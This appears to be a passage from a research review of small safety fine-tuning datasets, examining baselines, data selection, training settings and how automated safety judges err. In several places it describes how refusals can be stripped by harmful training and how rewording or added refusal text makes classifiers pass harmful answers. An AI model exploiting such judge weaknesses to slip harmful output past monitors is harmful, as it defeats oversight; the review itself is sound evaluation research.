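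Zhang and colleagues explain this by the direction in which training moves the weights. They found that the update from one general refusal overlapped heavily with the average update from a whole safety set, at 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Different refusals push the weights in much the same direction, so repeating one example can have a similar effect to training on many. They also report that most of the update lies in a few directions, but they don't give comparable figures for other kinds of training data, so this may not be specific to safety.

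Every model in the experiment had been safe before, so the result shows that a single example can restore safety, but not whether it could create safety in a model that never had any. The same uncertainty applies to the ten-example experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probably the model s1.1-7B was trained from, had a safety rate of 82.8% on the same three tests. The ten examples may have mostly undone the damage from reasoning training, although they raised the model's safety rate above 82.8%. *DANGERLENS* (2026) also cites work showing that a model's earlier alignment affects the results of aligning it again.

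This explanation fits STAR-1's main results less well. As Tsatsos notes, DeepSeek made its distilled models of 7 to 32 billion parameters directly from base models, without the developer's instruct training. Whatever safety STAR-1 did not add to those models would have to come from pretraining or from the examples DeepSeek used for distillation. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), attacks succeeded 44% of the time against an ordinary base model and 11% of the time against one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. A fine-tuning set tested on the second model would start with a large advantage.

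In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) first tried to remove inherited safety from four small instruct models. They trained the models on 15,582 harmful questions and answers, a step they call Safety-Reset, and checked that general ability changed by less than 1% on average. They then applied their own method, in which automated evaluators compare the model's answers and the model learns from the better ones. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the resulting models' safety scores were 41.2% better than those of the reset models. They were also 17.1% better than those of models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled comparisons, although the new method used 6 to 11 times less data.

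Resetting a model with harmful training is a sensible control, because it avoids crediting a recipe with refusals that were already there. But Zhang and colleagues' work raises the possibility that harmful training hides old refusals without erasing them. Saha and colleagues used over fifteen times as many harmful examples as Zhang and colleagues' largest set (own calculation), which may or may not be enough to erase them. Researchers could test this by giving the reset models a single safe example and seeing whether the refusals return at once. Resetting also makes the starting point artificially bad, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the size of the improvement. Starting from a base model, as Li and colleagues did, avoids the developer's safety training but not whatever the model picked up in pretraining.

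### Does the cause matter?

A small dataset is the right tool when a model already has most of what it needs to be safe, and someone who needs a safer model quickly may not care where the safety comes from. R1-ACT takes 90 minutes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, and its examples average 171 tokens, compared with 1,052 for SafeChain. A company whose customers fine-tune its models could restore lost refusals at very little cost. The source of the safety matters when a researcher claims that one dataset is better designed than another, or expects the same dataset to work on a model with a different training history.

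The choice of examples also matters. In *Safety at One Shot*, a damaged Llama-2 model still complied with 16.4% of harmful requests after training on a refusal about malware, but with none after training on a general refusal. The choice matters even more when other training works against safety. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mixed 1% safety data into training for seven ordinary tasks. When the safety examples were chosen at random, harmful requests to Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 59.23% of the time on average. When they were chosen because the model's own answers to them were furthest from a refusal, the figure was 13.70%. Both sets came from the same source and were the same size, so this difference, unlike the one between STAR-1 and its rivals, is evidence that selection itself can matter.

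## Is the large-data model a fair comparison?

In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues compared two samples of the same size from one source, so only selection or chance could explain the difference. But a small curated set and a large dataset usually differ in several ways at once, any of which could make the small set look better.

| What differs | Meaning | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How many examples there are | Train on a random sample of the large dataset, then on all of it |
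| Source | Who wrote the prompts and answers | Train on equally large random samples from each source, with the same mix of prompt types |
| Composition | The shares of harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and general instructions | Keep the sources and the total fixed and change the shares |
| Selection | The rule for picking examples from a pool | Compare selected with random examples from the same pool, in the same number and mix |
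| Training settings | Learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), passes through the data, batch size | Tune the settings separately for each dataset, on prompts unrelated to either |

An experiment can easily change two of these at once by accident. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, tried to isolate the effect of composition. It kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and raised the share of general data from 10% to 60% across six training runs. But the total also rose, from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500 (own calculation), so the runs also differed in size and training length. The paper calls the result exploratory because its tests were small.

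### The controls for Less is Safer

Li and colleagues ran several of these controls for their 2,400-example dataset, LIS. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the F1 score for Qwen3.5-9B-Base in the last column. The unsafe and over-refusal rates were calculated for this report from the published recall and precision.

| Training set | Examples | Unsafe | Over-refusal | F1 (Llama) | F1 (Qwen) |
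|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 64.34 | 76.91 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 66.96 | 73.95 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random sample | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 67.84 | 77.25 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 65.48 | 75.83 |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 71.46 | 76.63 |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.38 | 79.67 |
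| LIS, harmful requests only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% | 60.26 | – |
| LIS, harmless requests only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% | 76.96 | – |
| LIS, half and half | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.32 | 87.09 |

Size makes little difference for the TRIDENT datasets. On Llama, a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge score 64.34 and all 19,000 score 66.96. With TRIDENT-Core, the random sample does slightly better than the full set, and on Qwen the random samples from both datasets do slightly better. Beating the full TRIDENT-Edge dataset is about as hard as beating a random eighth of it, so the result that 2,400 examples beat 19,000 is almost no evidence about the effect of size.

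Training on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples instead of 2,400 raises F1 by 7.9 points on Llama and 3.0 on Qwen (own calculation). On Llama, most of the improvement in safety is on disguised requests. In one test of these requests, the unsafe rate falls from 33.1% to 14.9%. WildJailbreak contains tens of thousands of disguised requests that combine different tricks, so a small sample may miss many of these combinations.

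Li and colleagues used their feature-coverage method to pick 2,400 harmful requests from TRIDENT-Edge and trained a model on those alone. Its F1 was 60.26, about four points below the random sample from the same pool. The selected requests lowered the unsafe rate by only 0.2 points and raised over-refusal by 4.4 (own calculation). Replacing half of them with rewritten harmless prompts then raised F1 by 22 points. On these figures, all of LIS's 18-point lead over the random sample came from changing the composition, not selection (own calculation). Training on the harmless prompts alone gave an F1 of 76.96, higher than either full TRIDENT dataset, but the resulting model gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of harmful requests.

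*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the earlier paper that introduced WildJailbreak, reports similar evidence. When its researchers trained an older Llama model on the harmful examples alone, its refusal rate on harmless prompts written to look like attacks rose from 1.6% to 54.4%.

The half-and-half mix can't be the whole explanation, though. About 49% of WildJailbreak's prompts are harmless (own calculation), so a random sample of 2,400 examples matches LIS in size and roughly in balance. Llama still scores 10.9 points higher when trained on LIS than on this sample, and Qwen 10.5 points higher (own calculation). This is the paper's best evidence for LIS. It suggests that LIS has better examples, but it doesn't show what makes them better, because the sources, the prompts and the writers of the answers all differ. GPT-3.5 wrote WildJailbreak's answers, while the much newer Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote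 those in the harmless half of LIS. Much of the lead on harmless prompts also comes from one benchmark, FalseReject, whose method inspired the one used to build LIS.

Li and colleagues also rebuilt LIS with two other ways of identifying safety features, keeping its size and design. When a language model chose the features from their descriptions, F1 fell to 74.41 on Llama and 85.88 on Qwen. When they first trained the sparse autoencoder further on safety text, F1 was 79.39 on Llama and 87.97 on Qwen. The full WildJailbreak dataset scores 79.38 on Llama, so LIS's lead there disappears with either alternative, though it keeps its lead on Qwen with both. On Llama, the choice of features seems to matter mainly for over-refusal, which rose from 27.7% to 39.1% when a language model chose them, while the unsafe rate stayed almost the same.

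### When does selection help?

A separate experiment in the same paper does favour the selection method. Li and colleagues picked 1,200 harmful requests from TRIDENT-Core in five ways and trained the same Llama model on each set. Averaged over six tests, the unsafe rate was 13.1% for a random sample and 8.9% for their method (own calculation). Clustering the prompts by meaning gave 12.2%, and deliberately covering as few safety features as possible gave 13.2%, about the same as the random sample.

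This seems to contradict the TRIDENT-Edge result, but the two experiments used different pools, sample sizes and training settings. The TRIDENT-Core experiment used a learning rate ten times lower, which Li and colleagues chose after a large search, partly because it made differences between datasets clearly visible. With the settings of the main comparison, a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Core gave an unsafe rate of 3.1%, far below the rate for the best 1,200 with the TRIDENT-Core experiment's settings. Good selection may therefore help most when training is light, and matter less once the model has had enough examples and large enough updates to learn to refuse. The TRIDENT-Core experiment also doesn't report over-refusal rates, on which the selected examples did worse in the TRIDENT-Edge comparison.

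Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this more directly on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection to 20,000 general instructions. One method picked the examples at random. Another picked only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the categories of harm. They repeated both draws several times, and the table shows the average share of disguised attacks that succeeded.

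| Safety examples | Random | Selected | Difference in points (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% | 7.3 |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% | 7.0 |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% | 2.5 |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.9 |

Selection helped at every size, but the benefit was much smaller from 250 examples onwards, and adding examples usually helped more. A random 250 did better than a selected 150. Some of this drop in benefit is inevitable, because the pool has only 2,483 examples and two sets of 1,000 would share about 400 of them by chance (own calculation). Still, someone with a few hundred spare examples would have gained more by using them all than by choosing carefully among them. However, adding too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests, as Pham and colleagues also found.

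### The missing baseline

The LIS paper omits the deciding comparison, a model trained on 1,200 random harmful requests from TRIDENT-Edge and 1,200 examples from an existing over-refusal dataset, such as FalseReject-Train or EvoRefuse-Align. If Llama trained on this plain mixture scored around 82, anyone could get the LIS result by combining two public datasets, without a sparse autoencoder or a group of models rewriting prompts. If it scored 70, the LIS method would be responsible for the difference.

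A second baseline could apply the LIS rewriting process to random prompts, which would separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of selection. Neither baseline would require many resources, because these sets would be no larger than LIS.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, comes closer to this kind of control. The team also used sparse autoencoders, but to create new examples rather than choose existing ones. They looked for safety-related features that their existing data had not activated, had a language model write prompts about each one, and kept the prompts that activated the intended feature. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions plus various amounts of safety data, balanced between harmful and harmless prompts. In the key comparison, they used 8,000 safety examples, keeping the 4,000 from WildJailbreak fixed and changing only the 4,000 synthetic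 ones.

| Safety data added | Unsafe rate | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75 |
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75 |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00 |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75 |
| 40,000 from WildJailbreak | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25 |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75 |
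| 200,000 from WildJailbreak | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50 |

Accuracy is the average of the safety rate and the share of harmless prompts answered. Targeting the synthetic examples raised accuracy by 5.75 points at the same budget, which is good evidence that the choice of examples matters. But the whole gain came from a 15.5-point fall in refusals of harmless prompts (own calculation), while the unsafe rate rose by 4 points. The model became more useful but slightly less safe, so the team's statement that targeting improves safety is true only of the combined score.

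Accuracy with 8,000 examples was within a point of accuracy with 120,000, but not higher. All the test prompts came from WildJailbreak's own test set, which may have favoured the larger WildJailbreak samples. Accuracy was also lower with 40,000 examples than with 8,000, so small differences in this table may not mean much.

### Identical settings, unequal tuning

Li and colleagues trained models on every dataset in their main comparison with the same settings, which they call "strictly unified". This rules out one kind of unfairness, but settings that suit 2,400 examples may not suit 262,000. They had tuned the settings for their own dataset, LIS. The tuning mix contained 1,200 harmful and 1,200 harmless examples, exactly the size and composition of LIS. The validation prompts came from TRIDENT-Edge and the LIS rewriting process, so they were also like those in LIS.

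Training length shows the problem most clearly. Every model went through its data twice, with 32 examples per weight update, which works out to 150 updates for LIS and about 16,000 for WildJailbreak (own calculation). After so many updates on safety data alone, a model may have become more cautious than it was earlier in training. Cutting WildJailbreak's training to 150 updates would be no fairer, because the model would see only 4,800 of the dataset's examples. A better comparison would try several learning rates and training lengths for each dataset and use the best result from each.

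The objection has limits, because the shared settings were not far from the original WildJailbreak recipe, which also used two passes and 32 examples per update, but with a learning rate twice as high. The settings changed more for TRIDENT. Its original recipe used seven passes and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, whereas Li and colleagues made two passes and updated the whole model.

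Li and colleagues also trained on WildJailbreak without any general instructions, whereas *WildTeaming at Scale*, which introduced the dataset, mixes 200,000 safety examples with 300,000 general ones. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. More general data preserved the model's abilities better but reduced the gain in safety. Leaving out the general data could therefore have made the WildJailbreak model safer and less useful. How it affected over-refusal, where LIS has most of its advantage on Qwen, is unknown. LIS had no general data mixed in either, but its 150 updates gave the model much less time to drift from its earlier training.

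Other experiments show that training settings can have a large effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of better and worse answers from BeaverTails, once with a standard method and once in stages. On tests from other sources, 58.5% of the model's answers were harmful after standard training, compared with 23.2% after staged training on the same data and 24.4% after staged training on half of it. If a paper reported only the standard model with all the data and the staged model with half, readers could conclude that using half the data makes a model much safer, but the difference would come from the training method.

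The learning rate alone can also make a recipe look bad. According to *AsFT* (2025), adding safety examples as Bianchi and colleagues did kept harmful answers low only within a narrow range of learning rates. The paper proposes a competing method, so its researchers had little incentive to find the best settings for the older one. A test at a single learning rate could easily miss the range where the older recipe works.

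### STAR-1 against SafeChain

Wang and colleagues also ran a size-matched comparison, training two reasoning models on all 40,000 SafeChain examples and on a random 1,000 of them. They built a second 1,000-example set from their own pool, with an average quality score of 7.7 instead of STAR-1's 10. The table shows average safety rates.

| Training set | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
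| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 pool, medium scores, 1,000 | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Going from a random 1,000 SafeChain examples to the full 40,000 added only 5.2 and 3.5 points (own calculation), so STAR-1's win over the full dataset was a win over a weak source. Results from In and colleagues with SafeChain had pointed the same way. Even the medium-scored examples from the STAR-1 pool did better than all of SafeChain, so the source and style of the examples mattered a good deal. Wang and colleagues credit STAR-1's reasoning about explicit safety policies, which SafeChain lacks. That is plausible, but the two datasets' prompts differ too.

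The comparison between the medium-scoring and high-scoring sets is better evidence about the effect of selection, because both sets come from one pool. The high-scoring set did better by 14.3 and 9.4 points (own calculation). But the medium-scoring set is not a random sample of the pool, and if the typical example there scores above 7.7, the comparison overstates the filter's benefit. The high-scoring examples were also balanced across sources and categories, and Wang and colleagues mention no such step for the medium-scoring ones.

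Two controls are missing here as well. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the pool of 40,961 would show what filtering and balancing achieve together. Training on the entire pool would show whether the smaller set works better than a larger one whose prompts and answers come from the same process. Without that second run, Wang and colleagues have shown that their 1,000 examples beat 40,000 from another group, but not that they beat the full pool.

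### STAR-1 on top of instruction tuning

The claim that STAR-1 makes a model safer than the developer's instruct model raises a different problem, because the instruct model was not trained on STAR-1. Wang and colleagues also trained three instruct models on STAR-1's answers, which provides the relevant control. The table also shows the results with the written reasoning included and the results for the three reasoning models of matching size.

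| Starting model | Before | STAR-1 with reasoning | STAR-1 answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 7B, instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |

For Qwen 7B, the safety rate rises from 80.7% to 93.8% with the reasoning included and to 97.5% without it. The reasoning model trained on STAR-1 reaches 93.3%. The small set therefore adds to large-scale tuning rather than replacing it. The effect of earlier training is clearest in the smallest models, where the same 1,000 answers took the instruct model to 94.9% but the reasoning model only to 54.1%. These figures cover only answers to harmful prompts, so they don't show how many harmless requests the improved instruct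 models refuse.

### What was the instruct model trained to do?

A developer's instruct model is an odd baseline for a safety dataset because most of the model's training serves other purposes, such as following formatting instructions or playing a role when a user asks. STAR-1 is designed only to improve safety, which is what a test of harmful requests measures.

The two aims may conflict on disguised requests such as those in WildJailbreak, where the Qwen instruct models had their lowest safety rates. These requests often ask a model to accept a fictional setting or unusual rules, and a model that has learned to follow instructions closely may be easier to mislead this way. This is a weakness, but it doesn't mean that large-scale training teaches refusals poorly in general.

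The instruct model's developers may also have trained it to follow different rules from those used in the test. Wang and colleagues based their policies on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and used Meta's safety classifier as the judge. The Qwen developers had no reason to train their models to those rules. If they allowed a request that the classifier's rules forbid, the instruct model would lose points for behaving as intended, while STAR-1 would gain points for teaching the classifier's standard.

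The safety examples in a large training mixture are sometimes poor. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that a general dataset of about 300,000 examples contained answers to harmful requests that began with a refusal and then complied. Most of the model's safety still came from the dataset's refusals, and removing them raised the success rate of plainly harmful requests from 20.8% to 59.1%. Adding 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak lowered it to 3.1%. A small curated set might well beat the original mixture, but the comparison would be between good and bad safety examples, with hundreds of thousands of unrelated examples on one side. The model in that experiment dates from 2023, and current developers may have cleaner data.

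### Evidence that more data helps

Studies that find the opposite of "less is more" deserve the same scrutiny. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama 3 8B trained on public instruction datasets of very different sizes. Its test suite, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety, with over 150,000 questions that have known answers. Dataset size and prompt variety predicted the scores better than the curation method did. The researchers present this as contradicting LIMA.

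The evidence on safety is weaker than that summary suggests. Safety scores rose with size, but much less than instruction-following scores did. The public datasets also differ in source, composition and selection, so a correlation across them can't isolate the effect of size any better than LIS's win over TRIDENT can. Magpie, with 450,000 examples, scored 43.9 on safety, below both UltraChat (47.9 with 200,000 examples) and Tulu (50.6 with 330,000). These are also general datasets, so the study provides little evidence on whether a developer should write 1,000 safety examples or 100,000.

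*WildTeaming at Scale* varied the amount of safety data from a single source. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general ones made the model much safer, but the researchers needed up to 60,000 to get above 95% on a score that combined refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The first few thousand examples produced much of the improvement, and the rest still helped. Some of the tests came from the same process as the training data, which could make the extra examples look more useful than they would be elsewhere.

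The newest result comes from a different kind of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used it to train a small Qwen instruct model. The model resisted attacks better as the number of answer pairs grew from 100 upwards, with both the original pairs and a filtered version with clearer contrasts. The filtered pairs gave stronger results. Quality and quantity both helped in this experiment, so a developer with the resources would want a large filtered set. However, the larger sets also involved more training steps, and Guan and colleagues repeated only the runs with 100 and 200 pairs. A comparison that favours large data needs the same controls for tuning and training length as one that favours small data.

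## Can the automated judge decide which model wins?

Even with a fair baseline, a comparison depends on the judge, and every judge makes mistakes. The safer model usually still wins if the judge makes the same mistakes on both models, but the less safe model can win if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers. Safety fine-tuning makes this more likely because it changes how a model words its answers, and wording affects some judges' verdicts.

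### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a search for stock refusal phrases, like the one Röttger and colleagues tried. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores the rest of the answer.

A trained classifier is a language model that developers have trained further to label text as safe or unsafe. The best known is Meta's Llama Guard, and others include WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the classifier released with HarmBench, a set of harmful test requests. Each applies its developers' policy on what counts as unsafe and works best on answers like those in its training data.

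A prompted model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, given written instructions on what counts as unsafe. Researchers can adapt it to a new policy in minutes, but its verdicts may depend on the wording of the instructions.

Most judges label one answer at a time. A prompted model can also compare two answers and pick the safer one, which gives a win rate instead of an unsafe rate. Papers on small safety datasets mostly report unsafe rates, so evidence about judges that compare pairs applies to them only indirectly.

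### Shared errors and unequal errors

Let $p$ be the true unsafe rate, $s$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and $c$ the share of safe answers that it passes. The observed unsafe rate is then

$$U = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

The first term counts the unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. If $s$ and $c$ are the same for models A and B, subtracting one rate from the other gives

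$$U_A - U_B = (s+c-1)(p_A - p_B)$$

The factor $s+c-1$ is Youden's J for the judge. If $s$ is 0.90 and $c$ is 0.95, J is 0.85, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5. The safer model still scores better with any judge that does better than guessing, because J is then above zero.

Now suppose that both models are unsafe 20% of the time and that $c$ is 0.95 for both, but the judge catches 90% of A's unsafe answers and only 66% of B's. The observed rates are

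$$U_A = 0.90 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 22.0\%$$

$$U_B = 0.66 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 17.2\%$$

B appears 4.8 points safer although the two models are equally unsafe. More test prompts would only make this false gap look more certain, because the error is in the labels. Labeling errors can also reverse the ranking, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out for comparisons of attacks. If A's true rate were 16%, it would appear as 18.6%, and A would still look worse than B despite being safer (own calculation).

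A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still wrongly make one look safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with two systems that are both unsafe half the time and a judge that is right on 80% of each system's answers. The judge labels 46% of the first system's answers unsafe and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and passes 84% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 70% for the second system (own calculation). The paper also cites a real case from an older study, in which two judges often mistook one type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

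### Correcting the rate with human labels

Researchers can estimate $s$ and $c$ by having people label a random sample of each model's answers. Solving the formula for $p$ then gives

$$p = \frac{U + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

This is $(0.22-0.05)/0.85$ for A and $(0.172-0.05)/0.61$ for B. Both come to 20%, so the false gap disappears. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated judges.

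Researchers need to label answers from each model separately. If they labelled only A's answers and used the judge's error rates on those answers to correct both models' results, B's corrected rate would be 14.4%, and the false gap would grow from 4.8 to 5.6 points (own calculation).

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same thing with real models. Two judges marked answers to biology exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate by the true marks, but one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). It was judging correctness, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety judgements.

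Even separate labels did not make the simple correction useful in that case, because dividing by a J close to zero magnifies every small error. Fiedler got better results from another method:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(U_{\text{rest}} - U_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the rate that people found in the labelled sample, $U_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's rate on that same sample, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is its rate on the remaining answers. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, and at zero the estimate uses only the human labels. This method correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 14.9 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found methods of this kind more precise than the simple correction.

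Estimating $s$ for a safe model requires many labels because few of its answers are unsafe. If the unsafe rate is 5%, a random sample of 100 answers contains about five unsafe ones, which is too few. Labelling only the answers that the judge flagged would be less work, but it would leave out the unsafe answers that the judge missed.

### How much does wording change a verdict?

Four studies measured judge errors directly. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models prompted to act as judges, from five families and all released by 2024, on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. It changed one surface feature of the answers at a time, such as by adding an opening apology, a citation to an authority or a friendly closing offer of more help.

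In the first test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that differed only in the added text, so the right verdict was always a tie. The abstract's 98% figure is a net win rate from this test, calculated as the share of verdicts for the apologetic copy minus the share for the original. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic copy. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus came close to the perfect score of zero.

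The second test was closer to ordinary use. The judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to one model's answers. This shifted the win rate by up to 15 points, and by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. The 15-point figure is a better guide to the effect on a comparison between models than the 98% figure, which shows how a judge decides when nothing else separates two answers. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, of up to 29 points, but order can't affect a judge that labels one answer at a time.

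*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four classifiers that label single answers. A language model rewrote 100 human-labelled answers, half of them unsafe, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. Human labels for the new versions matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had not made the answers safer. The table shows the effect of the story style. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the unsafe rate that would be measured with each judge, before and after rewriting, for a model that is truly unsafe 20% of the time.

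| Judge | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Reported rate for a true 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 35.2% → 24.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 18.0% → 9.2% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 29.2% → 22.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 28.8% → 34.0% |

With the HarmBench classifier, a model that answers in the style of a story appears 11 points safer than an equally unsafe model that answers plainly. With Llama Guard 3 it appears 5 points less safe, so the choice of judge would decide the winner. Each error rate comes from only 50 answers, so a rise from 12% to 36% is 12 extra misses (own calculation). Bullet points made little difference to any of the judges. Some of the text added to mislead the judges led WildGuard to pass every harmful answer.

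Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added a fixed sentence or two before or after each answer without changing the answer itself. They used 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from a public collection. For the harmful answers, the table shows the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe", first with an added refusal and then with whichever of the six added texts had the largest effect. The last column shows how often a judge gave a different verdict when it received the same input again.

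| Judge | Refusal added | Largest effect | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

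The refusal had little effect on most of these judges. The two exceptions were a cheap general model and a classifier built for this purpose, and a safety paper might well use either. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and disclaimers and grade only the harmful content, the effect of the refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original instructions had already included a warning about answers that refuse first and then comply.

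The refusal's effect on GPT-4o-mini also depended on which model had written the answer. It changed 39% of the correct verdicts on Vicuna-13B's answers and 26% on Llama-2-7B's, but 8% on those of GPT-3.5 and of GPT-4. This is the unequal error that the formula shows to be a problem, although the harm topics may also have differed between the models. The answers come from old models, and Zhou and colleagues did not test the largest current models as judges.

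*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It uses 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, to plain harmful requests and to requests strengthened by several attack methods. It tests four automated judges on a set of answers, half harmful and half harmless, on which guessing would score 50%. Their average accuracy was 57%. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful would not have fixed this. For one judge on one model's answers, the AUC, which covers all thresholds and is 0.5 for guessing, was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

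The judges' accuracy again depended on the model under test. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's answers. The researchers attribute such gaps to the judges' training, since a judge that works well on familiar kinds of answers can fail on a different model's style or on the distorted text that some attacks produce.

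However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out nearly all plain refusals, which are the easiest to label and make up most of a safety-tuned model's answers. Only 22% of the flagged answers turned out to be harmful (own calculation from the paper's counts). The study shows that judges do badly on borderline answers, but it doesn't show that a typical safety score is no better than chance. Llama Guard, for example, marked all 313 of the STAR-1 model's answers on StrongREJECT as safe, so it raised no false alarms there.

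### Why does safety fine-tuning trigger these errors?

A small safety dataset can teach a model to repeat the same few phrases, as Xie and colleagues found with STAR-1 and DirectRefusal. This repetition can lower the observed unsafe rate without making the model safer.

A tuned model may open with a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway. *WildTeaming at Scale* found such answers in ordinary training data, and a shallowly aligned model could easily produce them. If a judge gives too much weight to the opening, it misses more of the tuned model's unsafe answers than of the baseline's, so $s$ is lower for the tuned model.

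The baseline's safe answers may also be harder to recognise. An instruct model sometimes responds to a harmful request by discussing the subject, giving general information or steering the user elsewhere, and some judges flag such answers even when they are harmless. A short stock refusal rarely causes a false alarm, so $c$ is higher for the tuned model.

Suppose both models are truly unsafe 10% of the time. If $s$ is 0.80 and $c$ is 0.99 for the tuned model, its observed rate is 8.9%. If $s$ and $c$ are both 0.90 for the instruct model, its observed rate is 18.0%, about twice as high (own calculation with invented error rates). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, also warns that differences in format between refusals and other answers can distort scores.

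None of the four studies compared the same model before and after safety fine-tuning, so this explanation is an inference from experiments with added or rewritten text. The errors could also favour the instruct model. Many disguised requests ask for fiction, and a model that complies may write a story. Three of the four classifiers in *Know Thy Judge* were more likely to label stories as safe.

The judge's errors are less likely to distort a comparison between two datasets from the same source, such as the random and full TRIDENT samples, because both teach the same phrasing and the errors should be similar for both. The riskiest comparison is between a model trained on uniform refusals and an instruct model that answers in a different style.

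### Could the judge explain STAR-1's lead?

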